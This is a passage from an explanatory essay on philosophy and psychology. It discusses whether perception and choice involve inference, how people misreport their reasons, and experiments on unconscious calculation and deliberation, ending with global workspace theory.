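Inferring must involve more than some beliefs causing another. Boghossian's counterexample is a depressive who always thinks about the world's suffering when he notices that he is having fun. One thought causes the other because of what the thoughts are about, but he hasn't concluded anything from the fun. Boghossian therefore adds the **taking condition**, which requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that.

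*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) connects this with responsibility. When people infer, they make the premises their reason for the conclusion. That reason may be good or bad, and they are answerable for it. Digestion can also go well or badly, but nobody is answerable for it in the same way. Boghossian concludes that machines, non-human animals and the visual system don't infer in this sense.

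On this account, size constancy isn't inference. If the woman on the road misjudges a car's size in fog, nobody accuses her of careless reasoning. But Boghossian reaches this verdict partly by stipulating, as he says himself, which kind of inference interests him. A vision scientist could accept his whole account and still use "inference" in Helmholtz's sense.

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith draws the line between reasoning and other processes differently, by contrasting a frog with a piping plover. The frog keeps sucking up pellets of birdshot rolled past it as if they were flies. The plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal that has proved harmless. Kornblith counts the plover as reasoning because it combines what it perceives with stored information, on the basis of what that information is about. Boghossian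 answers with the example of the depressive, whose thoughts are also connected by their content. This shows that a connection by content isn't enough, but the plover, unlike the depressive, changes its response when experience shows that the response is pointless.

On Kornblith's account, size constancy could be reasoning, depending on whether the visual system stores and combines information about size and distance. According to the process reading of "ratiomorphic", it does.

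### What the Tortoise wouldn't accept

The taking condition faces a problem that Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, described in a short dialogue in the journal *Mind* in 1895. According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, it drew no response in his lifetime, but philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple argument:

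- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B. He refuses to accept Z because he doesn't yet accept

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept C as well, and he does. But C is now just another premise in Achilles' notebook. The Tortoise can still ask why he should accept Z, so Achilles has to add that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. However many premises Achilles adds, the Tortoise still has to infer Z from them.

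The man who thinks about the wet streets seems to be in the same position. If taking his premises to support his conclusion is one more belief, it becomes a third premise. He then has to take all three to support the conclusion, and so on. And if he inferred that belief, he needed an earlier taking to do so.

Boghossian replies to both halves of the problem. He thinks the most basic takings come from intuition. It simply strikes the man that the conclusion follows. He also thinks a general state of mind can guide behaviour without further inference. A tennis player may intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. When it comes to her left, she hits a backhand without first deducing that she should.

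The tennis example may undermine the taking condition. If an intention can lead straight to a backhand, perhaps beliefs about rain can lead straight to a belief about streets. Wright (2012) recommends dropping the condition. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't explain all the knowledge people seem to gain by inference. He thinks it is enough for inference that one of the person's own representations depends on others in the right causal way.

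The taking condition is tempting because it would be very odd for someone to say, "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so." Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, compares this with G. E. Moore's paradox about statements such as "It's raining, but I don't believe it." He argues that a theory of inference should explain the oddity, whether or not it includes the condition.

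Most inferences are quick, and people rarely notice themselves taking one thing to support another. Boghossian answers that the taking can be tacit. Someone learns the steps for unlocking a phone explicitly and later follows them while thinking about other things, but she can usually recall them if the phone doesn't respond. The comparison is fair for habits of thought learned explicitly, but it wouldn't help Helmholtz, because Brunswik complained that nobody had shown that perception ever had an explicit stage.

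### Premises the person can't use

Even without the taking condition, size constancy wouldn't automatically be part of the woman's own reasoning. Smithies still requires representations that belong to the person, and the representation of the visual angle doesn't seem to belong to her. Stephen Stich's 1978 paper "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" explains why.

A **subdoxastic state** is a psychological state that helps to produce beliefs without being a belief itself. One of Stich's examples comes from experiments in which men found a woman's photograph more attractive when it was retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men hadn't noticed the pupils. A psychological state had registered the difference and affected their opinion, but they didn't believe that her pupils were large.

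Stich gave two marks of such states. People can't normally report them, and they are largely cut off from people's beliefs. He illustrated the second with grammar. Suppose a linguist's brain uses a certain grammatical rule to understand sentences, and she comes to believe that if the rule is correct, Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. Her brain's use of the rule won't lead her to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If she *believed* that the rule was correct, she could draw that conclusion immediately.

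The parked car spans 1.3 degrees of the woman's view. Suppose she learns that her telescope shows only one degree. She can't work out that the whole car won't fit, even if her visual system has registered its angle. But if she learns that her garage is four metres long, she can tell at once that the car is too long for it. She can use the car's length for any purpose, while the angle contributes only to a few visual judgements.

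Stich was willing to talk of inferences from subdoxastic states to beliefs. Size constancy could therefore be an inference from premises that aren't the woman's own. This fits Brunswik's survey, in which observers judged sizes very well and visual angles badly. People who draw from life learn to judge visual angles and can then use those judgments in explicit reasoning, so the boundary between subdoxastic states and beliefs isn't fixed.

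### Can the way something looks be unreasonable?

In *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), the philosopher Susanna Siegel argues that a perceptual experience can result from inference, and can then be more or less reasonable. In her example, Jill fears, with no good reason, that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, her fear makes his neutral face look angry. She now believes that he is angry because he looks angry to her.

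Siegel concludes that Jill's experience is itself badly founded and gives her less reason for her new belief than an ordinary visual experience would. If the way Jack looks to Jill were beyond criticism, her belief would seem as reasonable as any other belief based on sight, but then an unfounded fear could produce its own evidence.

Siegel therefore has to allow inference without a taking condition, since Jill has no idea that her fear has affected what she sees. In one of Siegel's examples, a customer in a post office hears the clerk talking to somebody else and finds herself thinking that the clerk is kind. The customer is responding to the clerk's tone, expression and way of handling parcels, but she couldn't say that these are what she is responding to. Siegel thinks that this is still an inference and that it can be a good or bad one.

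Boghossian would object that Jill isn't responsible for how Jack looks to her. Siegel's supporters can reply that people often can't get rid of a prejudice at will either, and it is still unreasonable. The argument's factual premise, that beliefs can change how things look, is more doubtful. In 2016 Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed many experiments in which beliefs or desires seemed to change what people saw, and argued that most of the results could come from changes in judgement, memory or attention. Jill may see a neutral face and judge it to be angry, in which case only her judgement is at fault.

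Siegel's view doesn't imply that the woman deserves credit for seeing the car at its true size. Siegel sets aside inferences whose premises are states of early vision that can't justify beliefs, and the registered angle is probably such a state. Suppose instead that someone had warned the woman about half-size replicas, she dismissed the warning for no good reason, and a replica looks full-sized and distant to her *because* she dismissed it. Siegel could then criticise how the replica looks to her.

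### Reasons nobody has thought of

The question of whose premises a process uses has a counterpart in the theory of action, which distinguishes normative from motivating reasons. If a restaurant's oysters are contaminated, that is a **normative reason** for a diner to avoid them, because it counts in favour of doing so even if nobody knows. If he avoids them because he thinks they cost too much, the price is his **motivating reason**, the consideration he acts on. If he has misread the menu, he acts for a reason that isn't a good one.

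The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that behaviour can have a good rationale that no one has ever considered, which he calls a **free-floating rationale**. His best-known example is a digger wasp that provides her young with paralysed crickets. She drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to look around, then comes out and pulls it inside. The inspection makes sense because something may have blocked or damaged the burrow while she was away, but the wasp needn't know this. Wasps that inspected their burrows presumably left more offspring, which is enough to explain why wasps do it now.

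The story continues with an experiment in which someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while the wasp is inside the burrow. She comes out, drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version, she does this 40 times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. An animal that understood why she inspects the burrow would realise that she had just done it.

In 2013, Fred Keijzer traced the story to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the observation of 40 repetitions in 1879. But Fabre also reported that wasps from another colony pulled the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Later studies, up to one by Jane Brockmann in 1985, also had mixed results. Cognitive scientists had nevertheless kept repeating the version in which the wasp never changes her behaviour.

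Keijzer's findings weaken the wasp's reputation as a mindless automaton, but not Dennett's concept, because a rationale can be free-floating however flexible the animal is. Stopping after three inspections doesn't show that a wasp understands them, since many simple responses weaken with repetition. The chickens that treated light as coming from above also fit Dennett's description. Sunlight comes from above, which is a good reason for the assumption, but it isn't the chickens' own reason.

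### Causing an action in the right way

An agent can know of a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a man visits his rich aunt. He is fond of her, and he also knows that she is likely to leave more money to people who visit her often. Both are reasons to visit, but he may be going only because he is fond of her. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that an agent acts for a reason only if the relevant desire and belief cause the action. Without that condition, we could say that the man had a reason to go and that he went, but not that he went *because* of it.

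In 1973 Davidson showed that a desire and belief can cause behaviour without being the agent's reason for it. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he didn't do it for that reason, or even intentionally.

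Philosophers call this a **deviant causal chain**. Davidson concluded that the reason must cause the action in the right way, but he despaired of specifying that way. Boghossian's depressive poses the same problem for inference, because his first thought causes the second, but in the wrong way.

One promising answer is that the agent guides the process, a kind of control Harry Frankfurt emphasised in 1978. A climber who lets go on purpose will shake his hand free if the rope catches on his glove, while the unnerved climber's grip merely fails. But this answer needs refining. Christopher Peacocke imagined a scientist who reads a person's intentions and produces the movements that carry them out, correcting them where necessary. The person's body would do what he intends, but the scientist would be in charge of the movements.

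### Deliberating for a reason

It might seem that a reason becomes the agent's own when she deliberates and settles on it. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in "Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012) that this can't be true in general. Their argument has four steps:

1. Deliberating is something that people do.
2. People often do it for a reason. For example, someone thinks carefully about a job offer because it would mean moving her children to a new school.
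3. If every action done for a reason required earlier deliberation, she would first have had to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to deliberate about *that*.
4. Nobody can complete such a series, so people do some things for reasons without deliberating first.

A critic could deny the second step and claim that deliberation just happens to people. Sometimes it does, as when a worry comes back at night. But people also start deliberating when a decision is important and stop when it's time to act, and they can usually explain why. The critic could instead require only that the agent *could* have deliberated. That stops the regress, but an ability she didn't use hardly explains what she did, so we would still need an account of how the reason led her to act.

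Arpaly and Schroeder think that people can already respond to reasons before they deliberate, and that deliberation improves this ability. Their argument applies whether or not the deliberation is conscious. It also explains why the driver who brakes for a child can be acting for a reason of her own. The child's presence guides what she does, and she could use the same fact to warn a passenger. The visual cue to the child's distance also affects what she does, but she probably couldn't use that cue for anything else.

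### Getting one's own reasons wrong

The driver can say that she braked because of the child, but such statements aren't always reliable. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. The leftmost pair got 12 per cent of the choices, and the next three got 17, 31 and 40 per cent. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and when asked directly whether it could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it.

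Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain their choices with common-sense theories about what influences choices. In one experiment, students rated a woman from her job application, and the researchers varied details such as whether she had good grades or had spilled coffee during an interview. The students' accounts of what had influenced them mostly matched the guesses of outsiders who were told only about the details. The accounts matched the actual effects much less well, except when the students were judging her intelligence.

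Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that such experiments often ask people about something they cannot observe. A shopper sees one row of stockings and makes one choice, but the effect of position appears only when someone compares many choices. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 shoppers would have chosen each pair. The actual numbers were about 6, 9, 16 and 21. Only 11 people need to have chosen differently to produce that result, so the other 41 could have been right to deny that position changed their choice.

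The shoppers may also have been right about their motivating reasons. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that people probably inspect such a row from left to right, comparing each pair with the ones before it. Position could then affect which pair seems best to a shopper, and she could choose it for that reason. If she said "The quality was better", she would be wrong about the stockings and would leave out the effect of position, but she would correctly report the consideration she acted on.

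That defence doesn't work for the experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues published in 2005. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had picked and asked why they had chosen it. On three trials, he used a conjuror's trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed 13 per cent of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something.

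Most people went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. Some of their explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any, so they can't have been his reason for choosing her. The researchers found no clear differences in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and those of swapped ones.

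This shows that people can invent reasons without noticing, but not how often they do so when nobody has deceived them. The choices were also trivial, and some preferences may have been too weak to remember well. People may even have come to hold the reasons they gave. In a later study by the same group, people who had been given the face they rejected were more likely to choose it when shown the same pair again.

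Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the swapping experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. With this help they detected 80 per cent of the swaps. The interview may simply have made them more attentive, but the result suggests that people can often remember more about how they chose than they usually report.

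## Experiments on unconscious calculation and decision

The shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice could see all four pairs of stockings and were unaware only of the influence. Psychologists have also studied whether people can do the thinking itself unconsciously, for example when weighing up a purchase or solving a sum. Some experimenters show people a problem and then distract them from it. Others present the problem so that people never consciously see it.

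### Choosing a car while doing a puzzle

In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and three colleagues in Amsterdam told students about four imaginary cars, one of which had more good features than the rest. Some students then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. The students who had thought about the cars did better when they were given four facts about each car, but those who had solved anagrams did better when they were given twelve. Dijksterhuis concluded that people keep working unconsciously on a complicated choice while busy with something else. *Similar Effects for Resting State and Unconscious Thought* describes the theory he built on this, in which conscious thought has a low capacity and unconscious thought a very large one.

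Other laboratories got mixed results. Dijksterhuis and his supporters replied in 2011 that the effect depends on certain conditions, including the type of distracting puzzle. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues therefore ran a large experiment that met all the recommended conditions (*On making the right choice*, 2015). Their 399 students read 48 facts about four cars or four apartments, with each fact shown for 2.5 seconds. The best option had nine good features out of twelve, two options had six, and the worst had three. Each student made one choice after thinking about it and another after spending three minutes on a word-search puzzle.

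The students picked the best option 58.2 per cent of the time after deliberating and 61.9 per cent after the puzzle. If we treat the choices as independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in favour of deliberation to about 10 points in favour of distraction. In six earlier experiments by the theory's supporters, the difference had been 31 points. Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that their data were 7.83 times as probable if there was no effect as if the effect was about as big as those six experiments suggested. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give an effect of that size a probability of 1 / (1 + 7.83), or about 11 per cent. The calculation is much weaker evidence against a very small effect.

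In both the old experiments and the new one, 62 per cent of the distracted people chose correctly. Among those who deliberated, 31 per cent chose correctly in the old experiments and 58 per cent in the new one. The new experiment therefore failed to replicate the poor performance of people who thought about their choice.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 experiments, including their own. Only 12 had found a statistically significant advantage for distraction, and 4 had found one for deliberation. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant advantages came from the smaller studies, as we would expect if small studies with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished. A standard correction for missing studies reduced the average to 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correction assumes that the lopsided pattern comes from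 unpublished results, and it could have other causes, but the large experiment doesn't depend on that assumption.

Some experiments still find the unconscious thought effect. Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, studied 822 people and found it in two of three experiments. In *Not Merely Experiential*, people who had solved anagrams judged possible roommates more accurately than people who had deliberated, but didn't make better final choices.

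Even if the effect were real, it wouldn't show that anyone had thought unconsciously during the puzzle, because people can form an opinion while they are reading. A student who adds a point for each good feature and subtracts one for each bad feature will reach the end of the list with scores of 6, 0, 0 and −6. She can then do the puzzle, remember which car she liked and choose it. In 2009 Daniel Lassiter and colleagues argued that this explained the original results. When they told people to memorise the facts instead of forming an impression, distraction no longer helped. The students in the large experiment also seem to have had an opinion early, since those who could stop deliberating whenever they liked took only 23 seconds on average.

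### What gamblers know about the cards

A better-known experiment, the Iowa gambling task, tests whether people can learn which options are good before they are conscious of knowing it. A player draws cards from four decks to win or lose money. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* reports that a player loses an average of $250 over ten cards from deck A or B, despite large individual wins. Ten cards from deck C or D bring a net gain of $250, with smaller wins and losses. Deck B is especially tempting because nine cards in ten bring a gain.

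In 1997 Antoine Bechara and three colleagues at the University of Iowa measured how much players' hands sweated before each draw. After some losses, healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from the bad decks. They also began to avoid those decks, apparently before they could say what was wrong with them. Players with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, didn't sweat in anticipation and kept choosing badly. Bechara's group took this as support for the somatic marker hypothesis. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, the hypothesis is that the brain stores links between situations and the bodily changes that accompanied them, so that a similar situation later produces something like a gut feeling.

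The interpretation depends heavily on how the experimenters found out what the players knew. *Emotion-based learning* reports that Bechara's group interrupted the game to ask players to tell them all they knew about what was going on and how they felt about the game. A player who thinks the third deck has been all right so far might well answer, truthfully, that she hasn't worked the game out yet, even though her opinion of that deck is enough to guide her choice.

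In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the Iowa gambling task with much more specific questions, asking healthy players to rate every deck and estimate its average payoff. Players who chose well could nearly always report that the decks they preferred were better, and they often knew this before their choices reflected it. Their behaviour therefore didn't require any unconscious knowledge of the decks.

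Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, questioned players after every ten cards and measured their sweating. Players' choices improved after they gained relevant knowledge, but the improvement did not follow a difference in sweating between good and bad decks. *Performance Under Stress* similarly found that unstressed players knew enough to choose well after the first block of cards. It also cautions that asking people to assess the decks at regular intervals may prompt them to reason about decks they would otherwise have judged by feel.

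Repeatedly asking players what they know may give them the knowledge being measured, while vague questions may miss knowledge they already have. Maia and McClelland's result also does not show whether players used what they knew, since a player could correctly rate deck C as the best and still choose it out of habit. But Bechara's group had claimed that players made good choices before they had this knowledge, and the more careful questions removed the evidence for that claim.

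Experimenters can try to rule out conscious knowledge by hiding the signals themselves. In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people learned from their earnings to bet after some hidden symbols and not after others. Lina Skora and colleagues tested for such learning in 2021 and found none.

### Sums shown to one eye

In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) used **continuous flash suppression** to hide whole sums from awareness. In this technique, one eye is shown the stimulus while the other is shown brightly coloured patterns that change about ten times a second. The person sees only the patterns, sometimes for several seconds. An older technique, masking, puts another image in the same place straight after the stimulus, but as *Definitely maybe* points out, it only works with very short displays. Sklar and colleagues thought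 that unconscious arithmetic might need more time.

In the main experiment, a sum such as 9 − 3 − 4 was displayed for about two seconds but hidden from the participant's awareness. A visible number then appeared, and the participant read it aloud. People read the number about 15 milliseconds faster when it was the answer to the hidden sum. This is **priming**, in which one stimulus changes how quickly or accurately someone responds to the next. Few people know the answer to 9 − 3 − 4 by heart, so they have to work out that 9 − 3 is 6, hold the 6 in memory and subtract 4. If the hidden sum did prime its answer, participants seem to have done two steps of arithmetic on numbers they had not consciously seen.

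Sklar and colleagues found that a hidden subtraction primed its answer but a hidden addition of three numbers didn't, even though people find the additions easier. They suggested that people finished the additions early and the answers faded before the visible number appeared. Shorter displays should then have helped, but when they tried them, they again found priming only for subtraction. They did find an effect of addition in a different task with only two numbers. After a hidden 8 + 7, people judging whether 9 + 6 = 15 was correct made errors 3.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.4 per cent after a sum with a different answer.

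These findings depend on whether the participants were unaware of the sums, which psychologists test in two ways. A **subjective measure** is the person's own report, either after each trial or at the end. A cautious participant may say that she saw nothing when she had a faint impression of a 9. An **objective measure** requires participants to answer a question about the hidden stimulus, even if they feel they are guessing. If they are right more often than chance, they must have perceived something. Sklar and colleagues used both. For the objective test, participants had to say whether the first digit of the sum was odd or even, so guessing would give 50 per cent correct answers.

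Sklar and colleagues excluded the many participants who scored significantly above chance, along with anyone who reported seeing something. These exclusions removed 25 of the 42 people in the main experiment, so the priming effect comes from the remaining 17.

### How a test of awareness lets aware people through

Excluding the participants who were aware is less effective than it seems. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) objected that scores on any short test depend partly on luck, so selecting people with low scores also selects some who were aware but unlucky.

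Suppose someone really does detect the hidden stimulus a little, so that over thousands of trials she would be right 55 per cent of the time. In a test with 20 trials, her chance of getting *k* right is

(20 choose *k*) × .55^*k* × .45^(20 − *k*)

Adding this up from *k* = 0 to *k* = 10 gives .41. She will therefore score at or below chance 41 per cent of the time, and a researcher who goes by the score will then call her unaware. Many researchers are more lenient and exclude people only if they score *significantly* above chance, which in 20 trials requires a score of at least 15. Almost everyone with slight awareness scores below 15 and so is not excluded.

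| How often the person is right in the long run | Scores 10 or less out of 20 | Scores 14 or less out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (pure guessing) | 59% | 98% |
| 55% | 41% | 94% |
| 60% | 24% | 87% |
| 70% | 5% | 58% |

If a hundred people all have a true rate of 55 per cent on a 20-trial test, about 41 of them will score at or below chance and count as unaware by the stricter rule. Those 41 will average 44 per cent, which makes them look as if they saw nothing. If they take the test again, they will average about 55 per cent because their bad luck won't carry over, an effect called **regression to the mean**. A longer test reduces the problem, but even with 200 trials about 9 per cent of such people would score at or below chance.

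Shanks checked this on real data from a visual search experiment, in which people had got faster at finding a target when the surrounding pattern repeated. Forty people then had to guess where the target would be in those patterns, and 14 of them scored at or below chance. As a group, these 14 had learned the patterns at least as well as everyone else, so they looked like a clear case of unconscious learning. But in the second half of the guessing test, nine of the 14 improved, two got worse and three stayed the same, and their average score was no longer at chance.

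The same thing affects priming. If two measures correlate at *r*, and we express each person's score as a number of standard deviations from the average, then the expected priming of the people we select is

priming score = *r* × awareness score

In Sklar's experiment, the correlation between awareness and priming (*r*) was only .198, and the 17 people left in the analysis were .785 standard deviations below average in awareness. Their priming should therefore be .198 × .785 = .155 standard deviations below average. Priming averaged 10.8 milliseconds across all 42 people, with a standard deviation of about 24, so the 17 "unaware" people should show about 7 milliseconds of priming even if awareness causes all of it. They showed 15, but with so few people the margin of error runs from 7 to 23.

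Shanks also points out that 34 of the 42 participants had scored above 50 per cent on the awareness test, so most had probably seen something. He built a simulation in which a single quantity determined both awareness and priming, so nobody could show priming without some awareness. When he selected simulated participants the way Sklar and colleagues had selected real ones, he found about 11 milliseconds of "unconscious" priming.

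The simulation shows that awareness could have produced Sklar's result, but not that it did. If regression to the mean fully explained the result, the selected people should have shown slightly less priming than the full group, but they showed slightly more. Shanks acknowledges this and notes that the difference is well within the range of chance.

He suggests that researchers use half of the awareness trials to select people and the other half to check whether those people are still at chance. Better still, they can adjust the display for each person until that person can't detect the stimulus, and then keep everyone in the analysis. Psychologists still disagree about selection. In a recent set of recommendations for the field, a large group of researchers agreed that experimenters should measure awareness on every trial and examine the effects of misclassification. *Unconscious cognition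 without post hoc selection artifacts* (2026) criticises the group for never voting on whether to select "unseen" trials at all, even though selecting trials causes the same problem as selecting people.

### Trying the hidden sums again

*Can we do math unconsciously?* (Retraction Watch, 2017) describes how a replication of Sklar's experiment came to be retracted. In 2016 Andrew Karpinski and his colleagues published a replication with 94 participants and reported the reverse of Sklar's pattern, with priming for addition but not for subtraction. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann asked for the data and found that Karpinski had divided by the wrong number of trials when calculating average response times. With the error corrected, neither addition nor subtraction had a detectable effect, and Karpinski retracted the paper.

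Karpinski, Briggs and Yale (2019) later published a new version of *A direct replication*. The sample was again 94 people, but this version reported evidence of a weak unconscious subtraction effect. Analyses of what appear to be the same 94 people have thus found evidence for unconscious addition, for neither operation, and for unconscious subtraction. Because the result depends on the method of analysis, it is poor support for a claim about what the mind can do.

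Moors and Hesselmann also reanalysed Sklar's own data. They could reproduce the published figures, but the evidence became weak when they allowed for some numbers taking longer to read aloud than others. They also looked for a side effect that number priming usually has. Someone who has just processed a 2 normally responds faster to a 3 than to an 8, because 3 is closer to 2. If people had worked out that 9 − 3 − 4 is 2, a visible 3 should have had some advantage over a visible 8, but the data showed no such pattern.

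François Ric and Dominique Muller had made an even bolder claim in 2012, based on an experiment that hid from awareness both a pair of digits and the instruction for what to do with them. The hidden digits 2 and 3 helped people respond to a visible 5, but only after the hidden word "add". To do this, people would have had to read the instruction, remember it, apply it to the digits and keep the answer ready for over a second, without being aware of any of it.

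Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, considered the original test of awareness too hard. People had to guess which of 25 possible pairs of digits had appeared, so someone who had clearly seen only one digit would still be right just one time in five. Seeing one digit would usually be enough to choose correctly between two pairs shown on the screen. The test also didn't measure whether people had seen the instruction.

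Tal and Mudrik had reviewers approve their methods before they collected any data. They tripled the number of trials and adjusted the display to each participant. They kept 126 of 269 participants. Of the 143 they excluded, 74 had scored above chance on one of the awareness tests, and most of the others had too few usable trials. So many exclusions would have made a positive result hard to interpret, but the hidden instruction had no effect. The result was the same when they excluded only the participants who had scored above chance on an awareness test. They also found no effect in a second experiment, which was closer to the original design.

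### One operation or two

Psychologists have much better evidence that a single hidden digit can affect people. In experiments by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, people pressed one key if a visible number was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. They were faster when a hidden number shown just before the visible one was on the same side of 5, as *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* (2024) recounts. This happened even when one number was a numeral and the other a written word, so the effect can't depend only on the shapes of the symbols.

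People typically can't identify a hidden number better than chance, yet the number changes how fast they respond. Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Number processing outside awareness?*, argue that comparing the guesses with the response times in this way is unfair, because researchers average hundreds of response times, and a tiny amount of information can produce a reliable average difference. When they put both measures on a common scale, they found that the response times contained no more information about the hidden number than the guesses did.

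*The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (Sackur and Dehaene, 2009) compared performing one mental operation with chaining two. In the chained task, people added 2 to a digit, or subtracted 2 in another version, and then compared the result with 5. For some digits, the right answer depends on doing the arithmetic first. When adding 2 to 4, the right answer is "larger", because 4 + 2 is 6, but someone who skips the addition and compares 4 with 5 will say "smaller".

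People could do either the addition or the comparison without consciously seeing the digit, but they couldn't add and then compare the sum with 5. This fitted Dehaene's global workspace theory, which holds that a result has to become conscious before other processes can use it freely. Doing the two steps in sequence was difficult even when the digit was visible. At first, people tended to compare the original digit, instead of the sum, with 5. They were partly doing both steps at once, and putting them in the right order was slow and took effort.

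Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether people can deliberate unconsciously, because deliberating requires using the result of one step in the next. Its result also conflicts with Sklar's claim. If people can't add 2 to a hidden digit and compare the sum with 5, it would be surprising if they could subtract two hidden numbers in turn.

But a chain could fail without consciousness having anything to do with it, because a hidden digit is a weak signal and errors build up from step to step. Suppose, to simplify, that each step has two possible outcomes and comes out right 60 per cent of the time. The final answer is right if both steps are right or if both are wrong and the errors cancel out:

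.6 × .6 + .4 × .4 = .52

Accuracy is 10 percentage points above chance on a single step but only 2 points above chance on the chain. An effect one-fifth the size takes about 25 times as many trials to detect, so an experiment that easily detects the single step could miss the chain even if people were performing it. A good control would show people a digit they can consciously see but only just make out, so that they get each step right 60 per cent of the time. If they got the chain right more than 52 per cent of the time, the weakness of the signal couldn't explain the failure with hidden digits.

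### Influence, computation and deliberation

It is well established that things can influence people without their awareness, and the best evidence doesn't depend on selecting participants. In 2003 Dirk Vorberg and colleagues flashed a small arrow and then a larger one that hid it, and people pressed a key to show which way the larger arrow pointed. They responded faster when the small arrow had pointed the same way. Under some conditions, lengthening the delay between the arrows made the small arrow harder to identify but increased its effect on people's speed. If the effect had come from traces of awareness, it should have shrunk. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* recommends looking for dissociations of this kind instead of picking out "unaware" trials.

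A hidden arrow only has to trigger a response that people have already prepared. Unconscious *computation* would require them to produce something new from the hidden information, and the evidence for that is weaker. Judging that a hidden 7 is larger than 5 might qualify, but after a few dozen trials people may simply have linked 7 with the right-hand key. Lionel Naccache and Dehaene designed an experiment to rule this out and still found priming. With hidden sums such as 2 + 3, people may remember the answer without adding. Tal and Mudrik distinguish retrieving such simple facts from applying a rule on instruction, and their experiments are evidence only against people doing the latter unconsciously.

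Sklar's experiment is the main evidence for unconscious calculation in several steps, and it has not held up well. These failures concern rules that people learn at school and apply to symbols at an experimenter's request. The visual system may still compute the size of a parked car in many steps, since it has specialised machinery and a clear image as input.

Even a successful chain of hidden sums wouldn't be deliberation, because adding 2 to 4 and comparing the result with 5 doesn't involve weighing considerations. The car experiments did set a task that involves weighing, such as a good engine against a cramped back seat, but the students consciously read every fact and could form an opinion as they went along. To test for unconscious deliberation, an experimenter would have to hide the facts and show that people weigh them against each other. For example, a hidden warning that the engine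 is unreliable should matter less to someone who also gets a hidden message that repairs are free.

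## Whether deliberation requires consciousness: the arguments

Experiments haven't settled whether people can deliberate unconsciously, so philosophers and neuroscientists have also argued about it from theories of what consciousness is and does. "Deliberation requires consciousness" could mean that the considerations being weighed have to be available for reasoning and report, or that weighing them has to involve subjective experience. Most of the arguments support or attack only one of these claims.

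### Why flexible reasoning might need a workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed **global workspace theory** in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version about neurons. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, such as recognising faces or keeping balance, and most of their results stay local. A result becomes conscious in four steps:

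1. **Competition.** Many results are candidates at any moment. Attention and the strength of the signal favour some over others.
2. **Ignition.** About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, activity for one candidate suddenly grows and sustains itself across distant brain regions. Activity for the others dies away.
3. **Broadcast.** The winning result becomes available to processes for memory, language, planning and so on.
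4. **Use.** Any of these processes can work on the result, and whatever they produce can compete for the next broadcast.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe entry into the global workspace as what people call being conscious of something, "nothing more, nothing less".

Suppose the woman on the road wonders whether the parked car would fit in her garage. Vision supplies the length of the car and memory supplies the length of the garage. Another process has to compare them, and others use the answer to plan where to park or to tell the car's owner. Linking each of 20 processes directly to every other would take 20 × 19 = 380 connections. With a shared workspace, each process needs only one connection in and one out, for a total of 40. The workspace also lets processes combine in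 new orders, so the theory predicts that people need broadcast for new chains of reasoning but not for a single practised step. That fits the finding that people could add to a hidden digit or compare it with 5, but couldn't do one after the other.

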